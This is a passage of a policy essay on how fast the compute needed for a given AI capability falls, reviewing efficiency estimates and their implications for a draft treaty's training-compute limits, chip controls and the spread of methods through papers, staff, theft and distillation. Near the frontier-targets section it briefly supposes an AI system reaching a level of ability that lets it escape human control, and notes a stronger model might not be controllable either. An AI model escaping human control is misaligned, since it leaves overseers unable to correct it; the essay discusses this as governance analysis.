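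These savings are usually called "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviews the estimates in his guide *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks the name is probably wrong, because much of the saving may come from better data.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is how far better methods let the leading developers go beyond what anyone has done before. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because researchers need only release dates, test scores and training compute. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to guess how well older methods would have done with amounts of compute that nobody tried with them.

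Catch-up may well be the faster of the two. Followers know that the capability is possible and may have read how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can produce a near-copy of the best existing model with little compute, but it does not by itself produce a better one. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for hardware controls, because it determines how soon a small cluster can reach a known capability.

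### Lines through the cheapest models

Researchers can estimate catch-up by picking a capability level, such as a certain score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and listing the models that reached it. They keep only the models that took less training compute than any earlier model at that level, then plot compute against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the yearly saving in compute.

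Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, estimated this rate in 2025 for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The estimates varied widely between capability levels, with a median of 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60× a year. Anson Ho reports Scher's overall guess as 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

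Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about a tenth as much training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. The draft treaty would have banned the first training run and allowed the second under supervision. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and uses more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

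Each line is based on only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. One of Scher's capability levels gave a rate of 30,000× a year. In an example from Anson Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, the two companies differed in efficiency all along. If the first model to reach a level used more compute than necessary, the next one makes progress look very fast. Critics suspected that a few such models had inflated Scher's results too. When Scher removed the most suspect ones, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

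### Fitting compute, time and capability together

The alternative is to write an equation that relates capability to compute and the quality of the methods, and fit it to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3× a year, or by half every eight months, which is the figure people quote most often. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3×, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

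Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the fact that benchmarks wear out. A test that separates the models of one year is often too easy for those of the next, so no single test covers a long period. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. GPT-4 has 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship:

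capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year.

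The estimate is very sensitive to k. If extra compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1× to 50×. Their central estimate rose to 9× when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. They left out models known to be distilled, and they assumed that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. They had too little data to test that assumption, and later experiments put it in serious doubt.

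### Reasons to distrust both methods

Both approaches have too little data. Companies often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so many of the models that matter most are missing from the data or included with only a rough guess of their compute.

The 2024 study also assumed that all developers at a given date had equally good methods, which is clearly false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

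Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores may overstate how well later models do other tasks. That would make the estimated saving in compute too large. Ho would adjust for this only slightly, because much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

The estimates also leave out some of the progress in post-training, which probably makes them too low. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. None of the estimates fully captures this progress because companies publish very little about the compute they spend on post-training. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models, which post-training teaches to work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics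 benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute.

Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls by around 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He adds that he might give different numbers on another day. Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found that most measured rates were between 2.5× and 3.5× and settled on 6.3× as a best guess.

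One reason to doubt a rate of 10× a year is that the models have not changed enough to explain it. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

### Savings that grow with the size of the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the 2024 estimate, which put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000×. They trained small models, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights after each batch, and the method for tracking word order.

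Most of these improvements saved less than 2× each, and their effects overlapped. The separate gains over an older type of model multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all of them was only 7.9× as efficient as the older type. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

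Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The main one is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A Transformer can use every earlier token directly. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, and almost all language models now use it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and measured how their errors fell as compute rose.

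Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The avoidable error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At these rates, a Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its avoidable error and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 18. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient in the smallest comparison and 29 times as efficient at a lower level of error. It is projected to be about 77 times as efficient at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017.

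The other such improvement is in how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that size and text should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas and did not test it themselves.

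They then projected the efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a gain of 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and all the improvements that do not depend on scale 2.6×. Multiplied together, and allowing for rounding, these give 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.23× a year. The total is nearly 12 doublings of efficiency, more than ten of which come from the two scale-dependent changes.

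The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so the projection extends almost five orders of magnitude beyond it. The final experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. A looser check, which also lets the fitted curves drift away from the measured results, gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. Anson Ho also points out that savings may grow with scale differently at larger scales. The experiments cover methods only up to 2023 and leave out post-training.

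The ranking of the changes is more robust than the estimate of total progress. In the tests that Gundlach and colleagues ran, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress. If that is right, part of the historical trend was not a fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains this with an imaginary case in which everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and then trains bigger ones for seven years. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would keep rising, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. But nobody would have invented anything new in those seven years, and a model as good as the Transformers of 2018 would need as much compute as before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models can appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs,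 but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

A cap on training runs would stop this kind of growth. It might also slow the search for new methods, since an idea that helps only in large runs can look unremarkable in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that small developers have gained much less than large ones. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only 20×, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips. This is only limited reassurance about hardware controls, because a hidden cluster, though small next to a frontier data centre, can still do training runs large enough to benefit from most of the efficiency gains found so far. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves undeclared would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a second and reach the projection's 1.3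 × 10²² FLOP in less than ten days.

### How much comes from better data?

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies' spending fits this argument, as Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more again, mainly through reinforcement learning and changes to how models use earlier text.

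Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and switching recipes between the same years cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was a small set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 text was selected from a far larger web crawl by a program trained to pick out the pages that improve a model most.

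Changing both at once cut the compute needed by 1.57× a year. Over six years that is about 15×, much less than the 44× from multiplying the two separate gains, so some of the gains seem to overlap here too. Patel and Han give several reasons their rate is so far below 3×. Their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, they used only public methods, and they did not test text written by other models. They also warn that the advantage of better data may shrink in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. Filtering also has a limit, because nobody can keep selecting better pages from the same web indefinitely.

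Byrnes, who says he is no expert on language models, reaches a similar view from a different example. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips. The last three factors multiply to 100× over seven years, or 1.9× a year. He also thinks some higher estimates count tuning twice. Engineers have to work hard to keep each new, larger cluster busy, and a company may record that work as better algorithms when it has only kept efficiency the same.

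Distillation also inflates the measured savings, because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the new model, not the compute used to train the stronger model that taught it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. The need for access to a stronger model also affects how the methods spread. Distillation cannot explain all of the savings, though. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and still found savings of 6× a year, although developers do not always disclose which models are distilled.

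| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs with public methods and text, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49×–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments projected to large runs, methods of 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8×–2.6× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of existing models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Existing models, with known distilled ones left out | 6× | 1×–50× |
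| Anson Ho | Personal judgement, all stages of training | 10× | 2×–50× |
| Scher | Existing models including distilled ones, 2023–2025 | 16×–60× | 2×–200× |

The ranges are not comparable. The first reflects only the noise between training runs, and the second reflects only a possible error in one measurement, so both make their estimates look far more certain than they are. Scher's range is an 80% interval around the overall guess of 20×.

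Estimates that include more sources of progress generally give faster rates. The lowest come from controlled experiments on pretraining, and the highest from comparing finished models, which also gain from post-training, distillation and some tuning to the tests. Someone trying to match a known capability can use every available method, so the broader estimates are more relevant to catching up. Around 10× a year seems a fair central figure, and 3× a reasonable slow case. A strict treaty might lower the rate by restricting research and leaving no new, stronger models to distil. At any of these rates, a fixed limit in FLOP would allow more capable models over time, and Barnett, who cites a range of 3× to 60×, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering it.

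### The price of running a model

The price of using AI is also falling quickly, and people sometimes quote the figures as if they applied to training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Among the models that gave the best value, the price of achieving a given score fell 5× to 10× a year.

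Some of that came from cheaper chips and from competition that forced companies to accept lower profits, rather than from better methods. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any company can offer these to customers, so their price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the researchers were left with about 3× a year from better methods. The best-known figure for training is also about 3× a year, but it measures something different. Byrnes thinks most of the gain the researchers found comes from distilling large models into small ones.

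More recent figures are higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13× a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question. Costs fell faster for mathematics (16× to 19× a year) than for games and puzzles (7× to 10×). They fell 75× a year when a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

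Someone running a stolen or downloaded model on old chips would benefit from smaller and more efficient models, which need less memory and produce more output on the same server, but not from lower profit margins or newer hardware. This helps only with capabilities that have been around for a while. Over the period that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied, the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3× and 18× a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer.

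## How long does a fixed compute limit keep a capability out of reach?

A fixed limit on training compute works against a given capability for only so long, because better methods keep reducing the compute that the capability takes. Suppose developers first reach it with C FLOP, and the law allows training runs only up to a lower limit, L. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the same capability takes C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. A legal run can reach it once that number has fallen to L, which happens when gᵗ = C/L. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time in years:

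t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of that, and lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the inspectors. The rates in the table come from the estimates already discussed. The lowest is from the earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

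| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.23× | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 2.8 |

At a given rate of improvement in training methods, each tenfold cut in the limit adds the same delay, which is about two years at 3× a year, one year at 10× and less than seven months at 60×. The rate matters more than the exact limit. Moving the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would add one year if methods improve 10× a year, but improvement at 3× rather than 10× would add more than three years.

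C is even harder to estimate than g. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If the treaty worked, nobody would train with 10²⁷ FLOP to find out, so C would be a guess about what the methods available at the time could have done with that much compute.

### What if the rate changes?

The formula applies one rate to training runs of every size, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some improvements save less compute in smaller runs. If so, the time for each tenfold drop has to be calculated separately. For example, if better methods cut the compute needed by 10× a year between 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP, 5× between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵, and 3× between 10²⁵ and 10²⁴, the three steps take 1, 1.4 and 2.1 years. The total wait is 4.5 years, compared with 3 years at a constant 10× a year. These rates are invented,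 since nobody has measured how savings vary across runs this large.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate of 3× a year. They worry that a jump like this might give governments very little warning that the limit was losing its effect, whereas a steady decline in the compute needed would give them plenty.

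Slower research would lengthen the wait. If the yearly gain fell from 10× to 3.2×, the wait would double from three years to six, because the logarithm of the gain would halve. If the yearly gain fell from 3× to 1.5×, the wait would grow from 6.3 years to 17.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. A cap of eight H100s, or of the total compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed half of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also predicts that models will keep improving under the strictest hardware controls, because some advances do not depend on compute.

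Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful that caps would slow progress, because of the gains that grow with scale. Their view conflicts less with Barnett's than it seems to. Barnett counted improvements without weighting them by how much compute they save, and most save little, so half of the list could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. But the most important improvement, the switch to Transformers, already had a clear benefit in the smallest comparison that Gundlach and colleagues made. Researchers could still have discovered that benefit under a cap, although it would have been smaller.

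### Do cheaper chips matter?

A limit in FLOP counts operations, so it stays equally strict when chips become cheaper or faster. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. The draft treaty closes this loophole by counting either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

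Falling prices matter when the barrier is money or scarcity. For example, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as covering models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A developer could have avoided the bill's requirements by waiting for chip prices to fall and then running the same calculation.

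*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines both kinds of progress in one measure, the performance a dollar of training compute buys. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that saving came from better methods and part from cheaper computing, since the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

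That doubling amounts to about 1.4× a year, which multiplies the gain from better methods. If a group's budget buys a thousandth of the compute it needs, and methods improve 3× a year, cheaper chips shorten its wait from 6.3 years to 4.8. If methods improve 10× a year, cheaper chips shorten the wait only from 3 years to 2.6.

### Who gets there, and when does a lead help?

Pilz and colleagues model performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the groups with the largest budgets benefit too.

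They illustrate this with three kinds of developer: large investors who push the frontier forward, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. The large investors reach a new capability first, the secondary companies later and the individuals last. Suppose the three can use 10²⁷, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. The secondary company reaches the capability two years after the large investor, and the small group four years after. By then the large investor can do as much with 10²⁷ FLOP as it could have done with 10³¹ at the start, and it may have discovered several more capabilities, some of them dangerous.

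In its simplest form, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, AI companies increased their spending on compute thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leaders keep many of their methods secret, so their lead can grow. But when someone publishes or steals a model's weights, other groups get the capability without waiting for training to become affordable.

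A lead is useful if a better model can undo the harm that a weaker one does. In cybersecurity, the leaders could use their models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and they could run many more copies of those models. Even then, defenders might need access to sensitive networks and government permission to act there.

The lead loses its value in two situations. The first is when performance is already so good that further improvement hardly matters, which lets everyone else catch up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The second is when a capability favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very good model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Similarly, if a model is dangerous because nobody can control it, a stronger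 model may not help, since the stronger model's owner might not be able to control it either.

A strict treaty also removes much of the largest developers' lead, because it restricts them too. Under the draft treaty, an approved run could use at most 100 times as much compute as an unannounced one. If methods improve 10× a year and everyone has access to them, an unannounced run could match the best approved run from two years earlier. At 3× a year, it could match the best one from just over four years earlier. Governments would still have far more chips for running permitted models, which would help with defences that need many copies of a model.

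### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a limit should rise or fall over time depends on what it is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers the most capable models of the day, for example to track how quickly they are improving. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to restrict one level of ability, such as helping a novice to hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That ability remains just as dangerous after the frontier has moved far beyond it, and it keeps getting cheaper to develop.

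Toner's essay responds to a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but a much more realistic way to reduce the number of groups that can build a world-class cluster.

The EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is mostly a way to pick out frontier models for extra scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using compute limits this way, as a first filter with a procedure for updating the number. If the largest training runs keep growing, regulators could raise such a limit and still cover the leading developers, but they would have to lower a limit meant to block a fixed capability as the compute needed to reach it falls.

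The same formula may apply to the draft treaty, although the treaty looks like a frontier policy because it is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Toner explicitly leaves the risk of AI takeover out of the argument, but the formula does not depend on who or what causes the harm. If some level of ability is enough for an AI system to escape human control, that level is a fixed target too, and the compute needed to reach it falls in the same way. The treaty's drafters evidently agree, since they want to restrict research as well as compute.

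### Can a model make up for less training by thinking longer?

A developer who has reached the training limit can still get better answers by using more compute for inference. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best one. Several researchers have estimated how much training compute this replaces.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published test results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on a test of PhD-level science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with about ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with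 a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times more inference to match the larger one's performance, although these two token counts differ by only 14 times. Pistillo and Villalobos give separate figures for mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check answers easily and discard the wrong ones.

| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 10× | 3× to 10× |
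| Ruiloba Portilla | 25× | 10× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

With a hundredfold saving, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The wait for the capability in the first example would then drop from 3 years to 1 at 10× a year, and from 6.3 years to 2.1 at 3× a year. For mathematics and coding, there might be no wait. In a similar example from Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10²⁷.

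These savings are limited because performance usually stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among models from every period studied. On most of the tests, though, the amount of reasoning that helps has grown over time. Larger models also benefit from longer reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, gained five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. Some of the saving is also already in use, because today's best models reason at length by default. If the first model to reach a capability needed long reasoning to do it, a smaller model has less room to catch up by reasoning longer.

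The compute needed per answer is a weaker obstacle for someone with a single task. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens. A server producing 1,000 tokens per second would write ten thousand times as much in less than three hours, and a million times as much in just under 12 days. No company could offer that to millions of customers, but an attacker might need only one good answer. Ord makes this point about chemical and biological weapons. I expect hacking to benefit more, because a program can test an attack on a copy of the software, while checking a recipe for a pathogen requires a laboratory.

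Developers can also use inference to produce better training data. They have a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers directly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through thousands of possible moves with its own network, trained the network to predict the results of the search, and searched again with the improved network. After 40 days it played far better than any human, and at a professional level even without search. Ord doubts the method will transfer easily to language models, and as of October 2025 had seen no company succeed with it.

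The EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but the draft treaty might not. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so generating text beforehand with an existing model might count as ordinary inference. Inspectors would at least see that text if the new run used more than 10²² FLOP, because the developer has to show them all its data.

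Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adding heavy inference to a model's training total, using an exchange rate like those in the table. This is hard to apply to a ban, because nobody knows before training how much inference later users will run. It is simpler to set the limit lower as a safety margin. If inference can substitute for a 100-fold increase in training compute, a ban at 10²² FLOP delays a capability for as long as a ban at 10²⁴ appeared to.

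### What happens if governments keep lowering the limit?

To hold a capability back for longer than the waiting time, governments have to lower the limit as quickly as methods improve. If methods improve 3× a year, the limit has to halve every seven or eight months, and at 10× a year, every three to four. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block a cut, and the limit would become weaker every month that they disagreed.

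The first cuts to the compute limit would affect few developers. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had gone above 10²⁴. But there were already hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP and even more above 10²², and developers have trained many more since. A ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls tenfold each year to match a 10× yearly efficiency gain would reach 10²² after two years and 10²⁰ after four. DeepMind used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP to train an early version of AlphaFold, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The treaty's separate limit on further training of older models starts at 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate, it would fall in less than four years to the compute used in the earlier fine-tuning example, which takes a single server about 40 minutes. If the efficiency gain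 were 3× a year, these declines would take about twice as long.

Supervision would also have to cover smaller training runs, and the treaty's rules are demanding. A developer must hand over code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and agree in advance on any small changes it might make during the run. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. These rules are reasonable for a training run that costs millions of dollars. But a run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week, which would cost under $10,000 at $3 per chip per hour. If the reporting limit fell to 10²¹ FLOP, two governments would have to send inspectors to approve runs that cost less than $1,000. The technical body could exempt safe categories, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but then someone would have to check that the exempt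 projects belong in those categories.

The limit on undeclared clusters has to shrink as well. Scher and colleagues say that if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, or in 14 months at 10× a year. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be morally wrong to try. Barnett expects compute governance to become infeasible once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

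Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough piece of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed like this, which is one reason nuclear weapons treaties have been workable.

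This is a strong argument against relying on repeated cuts to the limit, and it is why the treaty also restricts research. If those restrictions held the yearly gain to 1.5×, governments would need to cut the limit tenfold every five or six years, rather than every year as they would at 10×. Toner accepts limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but not attempts to prevent it indefinitely. The formula supports that view unless governments can slow the improvement in methods.

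## Can the methods that save compute be kept from spreading?

Governments could slow the fall in compute requirements by stopping known methods from reaching new groups, or by making it harder to invent new methods. Chip controls do almost nothing to stop known methods from spreading. They might slow invention, though the evidence is mixed.

### Papers, staff and stolen secrets

Most of the training methods in today's open-weight models first appeared in research papers. Of the 36 pretraining improvements in Barnett's 2025 catalogue, DeepSeek-V3 used 17, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. Even that count may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Another five of the 36 are in both DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3: the Transformer, from Google; a way of saving memory, from Microsoft; a way of encoding word order, from a Chinese company; and two methods from British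 and German universities.

Some companies still publish a lot. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, said that its core methods and papers were public and would stay so, according to 快科技's *K3火了之后Kimi回应质疑* (2026). In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) reported Huang's claim that a new optimiser lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as it otherwise would from 40 trillion, which would halve the cost. This is a company praising its own product, but if the claim is roughly right, any developer who reads the papers can get the same saving without doing the research. Chip controls affect only how large a training run that developer can use it on.

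The leading American companies are more secretive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

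Employees can take secrets like these to a competitor, and a government would not notice even if it tracked every chip in the world. California, where many of the leading companies are, does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs without taking any files can still remember which ideas worked and which failed, and knowing the failures can save the new employer a lot of compute. Some people take files too. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

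Other researchers may also rediscover a secret method, or find a different one that does the same job. Google's grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which came out a year apart, both cut the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Chip controls could plausibly slow rediscovery, because it takes experiments run on chips, but not the other ways that methods spread without a stronger model to copy.

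### What do weights reveal about how a model was made?

Someone who steals or downloads a model learns only part of how it was made. To run the model, they need its design: the number of layers, the number and size of the experts, how the model refers back to earlier text, and how it splits text into tokens. About ten of the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue concern these things, so anyone can learn them from a published model. Most of the others, including a way of removing repeated lines from the training text and several ways of dividing the work among many chips, leave little or no trace in the weights.

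The training text is the biggest omission. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better text saved about three times as much compute as better recipes did. A model can repeat fragments it has memorised, but nobody can reconstruct trillions of tokens from its weights. The weights also don't show which problems the developer used for reinforcement learning, or which experiments failed.

A thief can get around much of this by using the stolen model to train a smaller one. The stolen model can write training text and grade the smaller model's answers. With the weights, the thief can also see the probability the stolen model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the single token it outputs. The original developer cannot cut off access or see that this is happening.

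### Distillation through paid access

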